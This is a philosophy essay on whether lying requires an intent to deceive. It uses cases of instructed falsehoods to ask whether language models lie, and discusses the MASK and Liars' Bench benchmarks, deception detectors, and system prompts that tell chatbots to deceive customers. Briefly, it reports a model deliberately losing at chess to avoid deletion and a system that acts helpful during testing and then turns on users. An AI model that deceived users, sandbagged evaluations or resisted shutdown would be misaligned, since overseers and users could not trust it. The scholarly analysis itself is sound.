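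It is less clear that the slaves mislead Crassus about anyone's reliability. Nearly all the men on the hillside are lying, so he is right not to trust any of them. But Krstić's comparison with obvious liars doesn't fit the slaves well. If it were obvious *which* men were lying, Crassus could identify Spartacus by elimination. Their plan works only if he thinks each of them could be telling the truth. The same applies to the pupils who confess to breaking the window. Krstić is right that Crassus and the teacher can no longer learn the truth from testimony, but this is only because they can't dismiss the individual lies.

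It also matters how far the hearer's trust falls. Trpin and colleagues represent trust as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is complete trust, 0 complete distrust and 0.5 neither. Krstić's liar needs his hearer to end up in the middle of this scale. In one of their examples, a weatherman forecasts rain, and a viewer, Larry, sees him playing golf that day. The next time the weatherman forecasts rain, Larry takes it as a sign that the weather will be fine. If the ferry manager distrusted the engineer in this way, his honest report would become evidence that the gate was locked, and her credence that it was locked could rise to 0.9. A crew who wanted this would be trying to make her believe a falsehood.

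Krstić's account also makes it harder to accept that knowledge-lies are less bad than other lies. He connects them with Kant's idea that if we allowed people to lie whenever they felt like it, nobody would believe statements in general. On this account, a knowledge-liar harms honest speakers as well as his hearer. The engineer, for example, told the truth about a safety gate, but the manager ignores him because of what his colleagues said. So even if Krstić is right that these lies aren't deceptive, Sorensen may still be wrong about how bad they are.

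### What would a graded clause require?

A deceptionist who agrees with Staffel and Fallis can amend the intent-to-deceive clause so that a liar need only intend to raise her hearer's credence in a falsehood. This doesn't affect most ordinary lies, since someone who wants to convince her hearer of a falsehood also wants to make him more confident in it. It matters when the speaker expects her hearer to remain undecided or to go on thinking that what she said is false.

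The amended clause leaves open how large the rise has to be. The tenth of ten captives raises Crassus's credence in his claim by 0.1, but the last of a thousand raises it by only 0.001. If every rise counts, the last man intends to deceive Crassus by changing his credence too little for anyone to notice. If only larger rises count, the deceptionist has to say where the line is and why.

Krauss's comparison with theft supports counting every rise in the hearer's credence as deception. Suppose someone defined theft as taking property worth at least $100. We would want to know why taking $40 worth wasn't theft as well. Krauss uses this to criticise the requirement that a liar believe that what she says is false, because a speaker whose credence is slightly too high to meet that requirement may be blameworthy for the same reason. A deceptionist could use it to criticise the requirement that a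 liar intend her hearer to believe what she says. If raising his credence from 0.1 to 0.9 would deceive him, it seems arbitrary to say that raising it to 0.25 would not.

This is a good argument against a sharp boundary. But someone who takes $40 has already taken something, whereas it isn't obvious that someone who slightly raises another person's credence has already deceived him. If a speaker raises her audience's confidence in a plan from 10% to 25%, she has made some progress towards persuading them, but she hasn't persuaded them. Similarly, since the manager still has the right opinion about the gate, perhaps the cook has gone only part of the way towards deception and never intended to go any further.

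He might say that he intended to make her doubt the truth, not to make her believe a lie. This is a weak defence in probability theory, because her credence that the gate was open and her credence that it was locked must add up to 1, so he can't lower one without raising the other by the same amount. Someone who wants her to be less sure that it was open can hardly deny wanting her to be surer that it was locked.

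However, some epistemologists doubt that a single number can always represent a person's state of mind. They think a range of credences, such as 0.1 to 0.9, represents someone who has no idea what to believe better than 0.5 does. Suppose the manager is in this position after she stops trusting the crew. She is less sure than before that the gate was open, but not clearly surer that it was locked. Krstić could say that a knowledge-liar wants to cause this kind of doubt. This defence is more promising than the claim that the lie provides no evidence, but it doesn't apply to the original cook, whose statement the manager does treat as evidence.

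A case that a referee put to Krauss raises another difficulty. The speaker's credence in a claim is 0.6. He knows that his hearer's is 0.9, and that her evidence will keep her from going much below 0.6, whatever he says. To bring her closer to his view, he tells her that the claim is false. If a credence of 0.6 is enough for belief, he has said something he believes is false, intending to raise her credence in it from 0.1 to about 0.4. The amended clause therefore gives no reason to deny that he is lying. But he is trying to make her opinion *more* accurate, and Krauss thinks that most people wouldn't call this a lie.

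A deceptionist can deal with this case by requiring the liar to intend that her hearer's credence become less accurate, as judged by the liar's own credence. The charitable speaker has no such intention, but the cook does. The deceptionist then needs a further change to deal with an example that Trpin and colleagues take from the philosopher Matthew Benton. A speaker is certain that a claim is true, knows that her hearer is certain it is false, and tells him it is false. She can't make him more confident or less accurate, because he is already certain of a falsehood. Yet she is clearly lying, and she expects to keep him in error.

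The clause therefore has to cover keeping someone's credence the same as well as changing it. It would then also cover the guide who cancels out the ranger's warning and the slaves who speak before Spartacus can. But it would require only that a liar intend to leave her hearer worse informed than he would otherwise have been. That is close to Lackey's view that concealing information is enough, since someone who hides a document may also keep another person more confident in a falsehood than he would have been if he had read it.

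The clause also depends on what "otherwise" means. If we compare the hearer's position with the one he would be in if the speaker had told the truth, almost anyone who gives a false answer to a sincere question will satisfy the clause. Comparing it with the one he would be in if she had said nothing would be more informative. The cook satisfies this version, because the manager's credence would have stayed at 0.1 if the cook had kept quiet. But Heart would not satisfy it if he always praised his colleagues' research and Head knew this, because his praise would then leave Head exactly as well informed as silence would. A deceptionist would have to say that Heart's praise wasn't a lie, or that he was trying to deceive Head about something else.

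### Why this doesn't help with bald-faced lies

Even a clause that counts the smallest rise in credence leaves out the cheating student. The dean knows he cheated, so we can suppose her credence in his innocence is 0. Under Bayes's theorem, she updates the odds of his innocence by multiplying them by some number, so they stay at 0 whatever the number is.

Suppose the dean is only 99% sure instead. The student's denial still gives her no reason to become less sure. She never punishes a student who doesn't confess, so guilty and innocent students have the same reason to deny cheating. If she thinks both are equally likely to deny it, the denial shouldn't change her odds. It also gives her no reason to distrust the invigilator who caught him, so Krstić's account of knowledge-lies doesn't apply either.

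Krauss makes a similar point about expected epistemic damage, which is zero if the speaker knows that his hearer doesn't trust him at all. He proposes instead that a liar must expect her hearer to be worse off *if* he trusts her. The student satisfies this condition, since a dean who trusted him would become less accurate. But Krauss deliberately words the condition to leave open whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A deceptionist can't substitute it for her intention-to-deceive clause, because it concerns what would happen to a trusting dean, and the student isn't trying to affect the actual dean's beliefs.

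The amended clause does help with speakers whose hearers are nearly certain of the truth. The gambler is one example, if he hopes to make his wife a little less sure. Another is a witness who denies being the man in a blurry video so that the jury will doubt that it is him. Both intend to raise someone's credence in a falsehood, even if they have no hope of being believed.

Non-deceptionists can treat knowledge-lies and bald-faced lies in the same way. In *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*, Benton argues that a person lies if she asserts something she believes is false and intends to represent herself as believing it. The cook represents himself as believing that the gate was locked, whether or not he expects the manager to agree. The student represents himself as believing that he didn't cheat, though the dean knows better. Benton points out that people who misrepresent their beliefs usually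 do so to deceive someone, so he can explain why lies are typically deceptive without making deception part of the definition.

A deceptionist may wonder how the student can represent himself to the dean as believing something when the dean knows that he doesn't. But people do something similar when they sign false declarations. A man who signs a form saying that he has no other income represents himself as believing it, even if the clerk who takes the form is his business partner and knows it is false.

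Artie seems to satisfy Benton's definition too, since he presents himself to the police as believing that Tony is innocent. He falls even further short of the amended clause than the student does, because he hopes his blush will make the police *less* confident in what he says.

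## Whose intention counts when a falsehood is said on instruction?

Most of the speakers discussed so far, such as the student and the cook, decided for themselves what to say. But people often say false things because someone else told them to. In *Lie for Me* (2022), Sorensen argues that the intent-to-deceive clause looks more plausible than it should because philosophers concentrate on lies with one speaker, one listener and one assertion. When people divide up the work of speaking, the person who wants the hearer deceived may not be the one who talks to him.

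### An employee with her own reasons

Suppose a builder has forgotten to order the tiles for a customer's kitchen. He tells his receptionist to say, if the customer rings, that the tiles are stuck at the port. She knows he never ordered them, but she says this when the customer rings. The builder wants the customer to believe it and not cancel. The receptionist may only want to stay on good terms with the builder.

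Sorensen argues that an employee who lies for her boss need not share his motive. Telling the lie shows her loyalty, even if the hearer doesn't believe her. Economists speak of a *principal-agent conflict* when someone who acts for another person has different interests from his. The difference here is small, but it is enough that the employee can make the false statement while her boss is the one who wants to deceive.

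Sorensen also discusses lies that the hearer is meant to catch, because catching one lie helps another to succeed. Suppose the builder is selling his firm and wants the buyer to think there is a rival bidder. He tells the receptionist to say that he is at the dentist, and he leaves his diary on her desk, open at an invented lunch with the rival. The buyer reads the diary, decides that the dentist story is a lie, and raises his offer. The builder wants the buyer to disbelieve the receptionist, but she knows nothing about the plan and may well hope that he believes her. Newey's definition, which accepts an intention to cause any false belief, covers the builder's intention, since he wants the buyer to believe in a rival bidder. But anyone who says that a lie needs an intention to deceive still has to say whose intention counts.

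According to Sorensen, many of these complications arise when something is nearly common knowledge. The customer might suspect that the receptionist is covering for the builder, and she might suspect that he suspects it, without either being sure. Someone lying for her own benefit would usually want to know whether she could still fool him, but the receptionist doesn't need to know because she will say the same thing either way.

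### "Madam is not at home"

Servants who turn visitors away are an older example of people who speak on instruction. A servant who expects the visitor to understand "Madam is not at home" as a polite refusal isn't lying, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to speaking in code. A servant who wants the visitor to believe Madam is out is lying. Non-deceptionists can accept both verdicts by saying that the first servant asserts only that Madam would rather not see the visitor, which is true.

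The example is more useful for deciding whose intention matters, because Madam and her servant may misunderstand each other. Suppose she means the phrase as a formula, but a new servant takes it literally and tries to convince the visitor that she is out. He has lied, although she never asked him to. Now suppose Madam wants a naive visitor to think she is out, while her servant assumes everyone knows the formula. The visitor leaves with a false belief, as she hoped, but it would be harsh to call the servant a liar. In both cases, whether the servant lied seems to depend on what he thought he was doing, not on what Madam wanted.

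Another servant might know that the visitor is a foreigner who has never heard of the formula, and not care whether the visitor believes it. This servant can't be speaking in code, since he doesn't think the visitor knows the code. Like the receptionist, he says something he knows is false because his employer told him to. Most people would probably say he was lying.

### Can a deceptionist explain the employee?

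A deceptionist might say that an employee intends to deceive the hearer as a means of pleasing her boss. Krstić's assistant presents false figures to the board on his manager's orders, in exchange for a promotion. He needs the board to believe the figures if the promotion depends on the board approving the project, but not if the manager promised it simply for presenting them. Bosses are usually happier when their lies are believed, so this reply probably covers most lies told at work. It doesn't cover a receptionist whose boss is listening from the next room and will be satisfied once she says her line. She may foresee that the customer will believe her, but if foresight were enough, the April Fools' columnist would be a liar too. She may not even foresee this if she thinks the customer has already phoned the port.

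Or she might be joining the builder's plan, as the youngest brother did when he repeated the story about the farm. This works better for someone who doesn't care whether the deception succeeds, since she can still help with it. But the clause would then require only that somebody intends to deceive the hearer and that the speaker knowingly helps.

It would also require a plan to deceive. Suppose the builder has started to doubt the receptionist's loyalty. He gets his brother, who knows all about the tiles, to ring up and pretend to be the customer. The builder tells the receptionist what to say and doesn't explain why. She says it, indifferent to whether the caller believes her, and the builder is reassured. He has deceived her about who was calling, but nobody wanted the caller to believe anything about the tiles. She seems to be as much of a liar as she was when a real customer rang. The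 deceptionist could answer that she thought she was helping to deceive a customer. That may be true if she wondered why the builder wanted her to say it, but an incurious employee might not have.

The deceptionist could instead say that the builder lies through the receptionist, who only says the words. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* discusses cases in which a person or group asserts something through someone who speaks on their behalf. In 2017, for example, Barack Obama denied through his spokesman Kevin Lewis that he or any White House official had ordered surveillance of a US citizen. If the builder asserts something through the receptionist in this way, he meets the traditional definition of lying.

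This describes an interpreter's role well. A court interpreter who translates a witness's false alibi isn't lying, even if she knows it is false, because everyone understands that the witness is making the claim. The receptionist could make a similar defense if she had told the customer "He says they're stuck at the port". But she said it in her own voice, and a customer who found out could fairly complain that *she* had told him so. Two people can also lie with one statement, so the builder's lying through her doesn't show that she didn't lie.

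The proxy reply implies, oddly, that nobody lied in the loyalty test. The builder didn't want his brother to believe the story, so he didn't lie, and if the receptionist only spoke for him, she didn't either. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska, who think that a falsehood meant to deceive no one is not a lie, might accept this. But it is hard to see why an employee who knowingly gives a false answer to someone she takes for a customer should be cleared of lying because the caller was really the builder's brother.

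### Can a language model assert anything?

When someone tells a language model to state a falsehood, that person is in the builder's position. Whether anything is in the receptionist's position depends partly on whether the model can assert things, and philosophers disagree about this.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an AI system to make assertions. Its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, which means roughly that they serve to describe how things are. The system must also be open to sanctions from the agents it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice with norms. Butlin and Viebahn think a language model with only its initial training fails the first requirement. Further training to give correct answers or stick to its sources may give its outputs a descriptive function, but they think the model still can't be sanctioned.

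Users who stop trusting a chatbot aren't sanctioning it, just as people who stop trusting a thermometer that gives wrong readings aren't punishing it. The receptionist, however, has something to lose if the customer calls her a liar, since he may complain about her or refuse to deal with her again. If assertion depends on being answerable in this way, the indifferent receptionist can assert things but present-day models can't. Butlin and Viebahn add that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions on their own behalf, so there could be an assertion even if the model doesn't make one.

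Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, a model can't lie because it can't say anything. Its readers could still take the words to have their usual meaning and form false beliefs. Nor would the argument excuse the person who wrote the prompt, since someone can presumably mean something by sending a friend a text that a cat typed by walking over the keyboard.

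Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. A chatbot's false statement would then be more like an actor's line than like the receptionist's story about the port. This may fit someone who chats to a machine for fun. It is harder to apply to a customer who doesn't know that a machine is answering her, because she isn't pretending anything.

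Other philosophers take a position in between. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds strong reasons both for and against counting some chatbot outputs as assertions, and proposes that chatbots are "proto-assertors". Marsili argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people feel torn about whether machines assert things. Both proposals seem sensible as descriptions of chatbots, but they make it harder to use assertion to decide what is a lie. Non-deceptionists usually define lying as insincere assertion, so if a model asserts in one sense but not in another, they have to say which sense their definition uses.

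In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on *Moore's paradox*, which concerns sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining involves presenting yourself as believing it. The models mostly recognised that something was wrong with these sentences.

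The researchers then changed what the speaker was doing. In one story, a teacher asks pupils to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". The models were more likely to say that this made sense than when Robin asserted the whole sentence, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points respectively. So the models' answers reflected the difference between reading out a line and vouching for it, which also separates the interpreter from the receptionist.

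In a further test, Zheng and colleagues described speakers with various beliefs and evidence, and asked each model which sentences it could say in the speaker's position. When the evidence showed that something was true but the speaker believed it was false, the models selected only the denial. Yet when asked separately what sort of speaker might produce a Moorean sentence, the models included this kind of speaker in their answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. Some models also mentioned Moore by name in most of their written reasoning.

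This means that a model's sensible remarks about what assertion requires are poor evidence that those requirements govern its own statements. It doesn't show that models can't assert. People follow rules of grammar that they apply badly when someone asks about them, and they might do the same with rules of assertion.

### Deception without an intention

A system that can't intend anything might still deceive people. Krstić's functional account allows for this because it defines deception by what a behaviour is for. In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, he starts with animals such as the female *Photuris* firefly, which copies the flashes of another species and eats the males that come down to mate. She flashes because flashing brings food, without intending to mislead them.

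Krstić distinguishes the *result* of the female firefly's behaviour from its *function*. The result is that she gets a meal, which explains why fireflies like her flash as they do. The function is to mislead males, since that is how the flashing produces the meal. A behaviour is deceptive if it has the function of misleading and someone is misled partly because it has that function. If a monkey mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives a leopard alarm, his call misleads the others but doesn't deceive them, because its function isn't to mislead.

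Krstić thinks people can also deceive without intending to. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to enlarge their pupils, which men found attractive. On one explanation, large pupils are attractive because they suggest sexual arousal. The women didn't know this and just thought large pupils were beautiful. Krstić calls them *deceptive* but not *deceitful*, because he reserves *deceitful* for people who intend to mislead.

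His theory of function comes from the philosopher Justin Garson. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that explains why things of its kind multiplied or survived in competition with others. A language model's behaviour might have functions in this sense, because training strengthens some ways of responding and weakens others. Suppose a company rewards a model for answers that human raters like, and the raters like certain confident but false answers because they don't notice the errors. Giving such answers might then have the function of misleading people, even though neither the company nor the model intended to mislead anyone.

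An instructed falsehood is different, because if training rewarded a model for following instructions, most of which had nothing to do with misleading anyone, the function of following them is not to mislead. Krstić discusses a similar case from the film *Yes Man*, in which Carl is playing a game that requires him to say yes to everything. Alison, who doesn't know about the game, asks him to move in with her, and he says yes although he doesn't want to. Krstić thinks that Carl obliquely intends to deceive her, because he knows that she will misunderstand. A model that follows an instruction may be obeying a rule as Carl does, but we can't assume that it also knows what the other person will think.

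Perhaps the function comes from the person who wrote the instruction. A forged invoice has the function of misleading people because the forger made it for that purpose, and the same could be true of a false message he gets a model to write. But this kind of function depends on someone's intention, whereas Garson's depends on a history of selection.

A deceptionist could require that a lie be the kind of statement whose function is to mislead, though Krstić himself doesn't use function to define lying. The indifferent receptionist's statement would meet this requirement. People tell customers false stories about delayed deliveries because customers often believe them, and that remains true whatever she cares about and whoever is on the phone. The cheating student's denial might even meet it, since denials of guilt presumably persist because accusers sometimes believe them.

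Whether a denial has the function of misleading depends on how we describe it. Denying guilt may have that function, but denying guilt to a dean who never punishes anyone without a confession works without misleading her. Krstić says that playing dead can have the function of misleading in a fight for survival but not in a play, so he can't ignore the context. A deceptionist would have to explain how much context the description should include, and would also have given up the claim that the *liar* intends anything.

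### What people say about robots

Survey participants have been more willing than philosophers to apply these words to machines. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) found that his 399 participants attributed an intention to deceive to a robot, said it lied as readily as they said a human did, and blamed it as much. The study was published a year before ChatGPT was released, so most participants had probably never had a long conversation with a machine.

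The results show that people don't find a lying robot absurd, which suggests that the ordinary concept of lying isn't restricted to human beings. This matters if a definition of lying is supposed to respect ordinary judgements. The results don't show that a robot has the intentions people attribute to it, because readers tend to treat anything that acts in a story as a character.

In a later study, 498 people each read about a robot that either lied about something other than itself, hid an ability it had, or pretended to have one it lacked. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024) reports that participants recognised all three behaviours as deceptive, but 58% thought the lie about something else was justified. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, participants rated hiding an ability as the most deceptive.

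The researchers also asked whether other agents were involved in the robot's deception, which is useful because someone who calls a robot deceptive may be thinking of the people who built it. An experiment could test whose intention matters to people by keeping the robot's false statement the same and changing only what its owner wanted from it.

### Three questions about an instructed falsehood

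We can ask whether the speaker thinks that the statement is false, whether the speaker is trying to make the hearer believe it, and whether the person giving the instruction is. The answers vary independently even among human beings:

| Speaker | Thinks it is false? | Wants the hearer to believe it? | Does the instructor want this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist who hopes the customer believes her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
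| Receptionist who doesn't care | Yes | No | Yes |
| Receptionist in the loyalty test | Yes | No | No |
| Servant who honestly thinks Madam is out | No | Yes | Yes |

A language model may be in the honest servant's position more often than people realise. Suppose a garage tells its chatbot to say that a repair costs £200, when the real price is £90. If the model has no other information about the price, it can't represent the statement as false, although the garage knows that it is. If the garage told it to say that Paris is in Italy, the model could represent the statement as false, because many of the texts it learned from place Paris in France. Anyone who collects examples of model lies needs to separate these cases.

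It is harder to find out whether a model is aiming at an effect on the reader. It would help to see how the model responds when she is sceptical. If it repeats the same sentence whatever she says, it may only be carrying out the instruction. If it invents a receipt when she has doubts, but not when she has none, this is some evidence that its behaviour is directed at her beliefs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the prompt may have asked for whatever would convince her.

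Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe a deception detector as a method for detecting an AI system's deceptive *intent*. One danger they have in mind is a system that pretends to be helpful during testing and turns against its users later. Nobody would have instructed it to do this, so if there is an intention to deceive, it has to be the system's own. A detector that only picked up statements the model represented as false could also flag a falsehood a user had asked for, and it wouldn't show whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

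We can often say what the person giving the instruction wants without settling either question about the model. A teacher who needs a wrong answer for a quiz and a fraudster who wants to rob a pensioner may ask for the same false sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that people can lie to one another through intermediaries that aren't persons, for instance by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. If the fraudster has a model tell the pensioner that her account is frozen, he seems to be lying to her in much the same way.

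However, the customer at the cash machine chose the false answers himself, whereas a model may write things that the fraudster never sees. Suppose he tells it only to get the pensioner to move her savings, and it adds that the police have arrested her bank manager. He wanted her to believe something false, but he wasn't thinking about her bank manager. When a boss tells an employee to say whatever it takes to get rid of a caller, and she invents a funeral, we readily say that the employee lied about the funeral. But if a model can't assert anything, perhaps no one lied to the pensioner about the arrest, even though she believed it and lost her money.

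## Is a falsehood that a language model was instructed to state a lie?

The fraudster's model invented the bank manager's arrest, but many instructions ask for a falsehood directly or even supply the wording. Whether the model then lies may depend on who reads the sentence and what they already know. Four cases cover the main possibilities.

In case A, a teacher writing a quiz types "Give me a false sentence about the capital of Australia." The model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The teacher knows the capital is Canberra.

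In case B, an airline has cancelled a flight because it couldn't find a crew. The airline tells its chatbot this in the *system prompt*, the operator's instructions that users don't normally see, and adds, "If passengers ask, say it was the weather." A passenger who knows nothing about the crew problem asks what happened, and the chatbot writes, "We had to cancel because of bad weather."

In Case C, a chatbot tells a knowledge-lie on instruction. A tenant has correctly worked out that nobody has serviced his boiler since 2021. His landlord has written in the chatbot's system prompt, "You won't convince him that it's been serviced. Just make sure he can't be certain." The chatbot tells the tenant, "An engineer serviced it last March, but he sometimes forgets to update the sticker."

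In case D, a researcher is testing a lie detector. She writes "Answer the next question with a lie. What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and the model answers "Ag", the symbol for silver. A program compares the model's answer with a list of correct answers. Only the researcher and her colleagues read the model's answer, and they know the right one.

Some philosophers think language models can't assert or intend anything. If they're right, the model doesn't lie in any of these cases, and any liar is a person. To see what the replies imply, we'll assume that the model can assert and intend things, and that it represents its sentence as false in each case.

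### What do the benchmarks count as lies?

Case B resembles many examples in MASK, a benchmark that tests whether language models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) start from the traditional definition and count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and is made with the intent of causing someone to believe it.

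Each of the 1,500 examples in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a reason to say something false. In a typical scenario, the model plays a media relations specialist for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination. The manager would rather talk about a packaging defect, to protect customers' trust. When a customer asks about the recall, the model blames the packaging.

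To find out what a model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Another language model then works out what each answer commits the first model to, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the neutral ones. The answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it conflicts with the neutral answers, but not if the model dodged the question or had no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86.4%.

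Among ten models from early 2025 or earlier, the lie rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Some later models do better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3% on MASK, though Code World Model scored around 45%.

The definition includes an intention to deceive, but the scoring procedure doesn't test for one. Ren and colleagues say that the intent is "built into the fabric of the examples", because they chose situations in which the false output could plausibly mislead somebody. They left out prompts like "Say that the Moon is made of cheese", which belong with case A. So they measure whether the model contradicts its belief and presume the intention from the scenario.

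Other researchers have also dropped the intention to deceive from the definition of lying. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of model lies, follows Fallis in saying that an AI lies if it states something it believes is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a similar definition but says that people ordinarily require deceptive intent too. The experiments on bald-faced lies and blushes make that doubtful.

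Liars' Bench includes both lies that a prompt asks for and lies that researchers have trained into a model. With trained lies, it is harder to check what the model believes. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. One Liars' Bench model was trained to believe that the user is male, but denies having this belief. To test such beliefs, Cooney and colleagues set tasks that depend on the user's gender without mentioning it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French. The Liars' Bench model assumed that the user was male in 49% of these tasks. Cooney and colleagues also built their own versions from a newer model, and the gender these assumed matched their trained belief in 78% of the tasks.

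Cooney and colleagues also built a set of prompted lies, Varied Deception, which is closer to case D. They kept trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each one twice, once with a system prompt encouraging honesty and once with a system prompt encouraging a lie. There are 64 prompts of each kind and about 5,000 answers in the main test set. Some of the prompts encouraging a lie are direct orders, while others use pressure or role-play. Half of them also tell the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

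The boundary between B and D is less clear than it looks, because MASK is also a test. The customer who asks about the painkiller doesn't exist, and the only people who read the model's answer know the truth. The model is like the receptionist whose caller was really the builder's brother. If a liar's intention matters, the case depends on who the model thinks its audience is. Ren and colleagues avoided names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe" partly because such names make a prompt look like a test. A model that recognises MASK as a test is in case D, even though its instructions describe case B.

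### What does each reply imply?

The table applies each defence of the intent-to-deceive clause to the four cases, with the non-deceptionist's view in the last row.

| Reply | A: quiz | B: airline | C: boiler | D: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | Not a lie | Lie if the model aims to give the passenger a reason to believe it | Lie if it aims to give the tenant a reason to believe it | Not a lie |
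| Deception about something else | Not a lie | Lie if it aims to mislead the passenger about anything | Lie if it aims to conceal the truth | Not a lie |
| Another listener deceived | Not a lie | Lie if it aims to convince the passenger | Not a lie | Not a lie, unless the scorer is deceived |
| Stretched intention | Not a lie | Lie if it foresees that the passenger will believe it | Lie only if it foresees a false belief | Not a lie |
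| Courtesy title | Not a lie | Lie if it aims to convince the passenger, otherwise a lie in name only | Lie in name only | Lie in name only |
| Graded clause | Not a lie | Lie if it aims to make the passenger more confident of it | Lie if it aims to make the tenant less sure of the truth | Not a lie |
| Non-deceptionist | Not a lie | Lie | Lie | Lie only if the answer is an assertion |

Everyone agrees that the false sentence the model writes for the quiz is not a lie. Deceptionists can say that nobody means to deceive the teacher, and non-deceptionists can say that the model supplies the sentence without presenting it as true, like a pupil reading aloud from a worksheet. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly distinguishes lies from false statements in jokes, fiction and role-play.

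The agreement disappears if the sentence is meant for somebody else. A table in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists requests for disinformation, such as a false news story, among MASK's categories. The user, like the teacher, knows the story is false, but he may want other people to believe it. On the view that a liar must intend to deceive at least one hearer, the model lies if it intends some reader to believe the story. It might instead be more like a ghostwriter, in which case the user lies when he publishes the story.

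MASK also includes prompts that ask the model to continue a half-finished draft containing a false claim. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 13 of these continuations as lies when MASK's own judge did not. In 11 of them, the judge classified the model as not having committed itself to anything. In one of those 11, the model continued a draft claiming that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter, and the detector counted this as asserting the claim. I think the judge's classification is better, since a typist who finishes her employer's false letter hasn't herself told anyone anything. But this disagreement is about what counts as an assertion, and people who agree about the intent-to-deceive clause could still disagree about that.

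The replies differ most clearly on the boiler case. The landlord has given up on making the tenant believe that the boiler has been serviced, so the chatbot's statement is not a lie under any definition that requires this aim. It is a lie under the graded clause, as the cook's story about the safety gate was, because the chatbot makes the tenant less sure of the truth. Lackey's definition also works well here because the chatbot keeps the tenant from knowing something he wants to know.

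MASK has no category for this, and its scoring would count only some examples as lies. Ren and colleagues treat statements like "some people say" as taking no position, so they would probably classify the chatbot's answer as evasive if it had said only that stickers are often out of date. They could count the actual answer as a lie only because it also says that an engineer came last March.

Case D is awkward for non-deceptionists. As in the case of the cheating student, everyone knows the truth. But the student wants to go on record as innocent, whereas the model doesn't go on record as thinking that the symbol for gold is Ag. If it had answered "Au", the researcher would have complained that it hadn't followed her instruction. A non-deceptionist can therefore say that the model gave an example of a false answer and asserted nothing. This is easier to say when the prompt is an open instruction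 to lie than when it describes a fictional customer for the model to fool.

### Has anyone deceived the scorer?

Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska think the student deceives his department even though the dean knows the truth. A deceptionist might similarly say that the model in case D deceives the scoring program or the laboratory that uses it. The program plays some of the same roles as a court or a department, since it receives and records the model's statement and affects what the laboratory does next.

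However, the program has the correct answers, so it accurately records that the model answered "Ag" and that this is wrong. The department treats the student as innocent, whereas neither the program nor the laboratory ever treats Ag as the symbol for gold. The researcher may later publish a paper saying that the model lied when she told it to, but this wouldn't give her readers false beliefs about gold either. So even if institutions can be deceived, the laboratory hasn't been.

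Case D would be different if the scorer didn't have the correct answers. Suppose a company trains a model with a program that rewards answers it classifies as true, and the program rewards the false answer "Ag". The program has accepted a falsehood, in the limited sense in which a vending machine accepts a metal disc as a coin. In case D, everything that receives the answer can detect that it is false.

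A test can also mislead the people who run it about the model's ability. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' scenarios, a chess-playing model reads that it will be shut down and deleted if its rating exceeds 1200. It then picks the wrong move in a position it solves when told it is a strong player. A laboratory that relied on this test might underestimate the model. On Newey's definition, which accepts an intention to cause any false belief, the model could be lying to the laboratory. But nobody ordered it to give a wrong answer, and the false belief would be about its ability, not the move. If the model in case D answers "Ag" because the researcher asked for a lie, it isn't hiding that it knows the symbol for gold.

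### Does the chatbot share the airline's aim?

The airline wants passengers to blame the weather, perhaps because it would otherwise owe them compensation. Its chatbot may want this too, or it may only be following the instructions in its system prompt, like the receptionist who doesn't care whether the customer believes her. Most of the verdicts on case B depend on which of these is true.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a model's output as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and if misleading a trusting reader would help to fulfil the instructions. This proposal is easier to apply than a test of what the model intends, because we can read the prompt.

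But the result then depends on how the operator words the instruction. If the system prompt says "Keep compensation claims down", the weather story helps only if passengers believe it, so the output is deceptive. If the prompt says "When passengers ask, say it was the weather", the chatbot complies just by saying so, whether or not they believe it. In both cases, passengers read the same sentence and the airline wants the same thing. The proposal seems to identify what the instructions require, which is useful, but the model may be aiming at something else.

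Case C suggests that the wording can still be evidence about the model. The landlord tells the chatbot to leave the tenant unsure but doesn't tell it which sentence to use, so it has to find one that will work. Its remark about the sticker suits this purpose because it explains away the tenant's evidence. If models can aim at anything, the chatbot is more likely to be aiming to affect somebody's beliefs when it makes this remark than when it repeats a line about the weather. So the table's condition is more likely to hold in the boiler case than in the airline case, although the airline's falsehood looks more like an ordinary lie.

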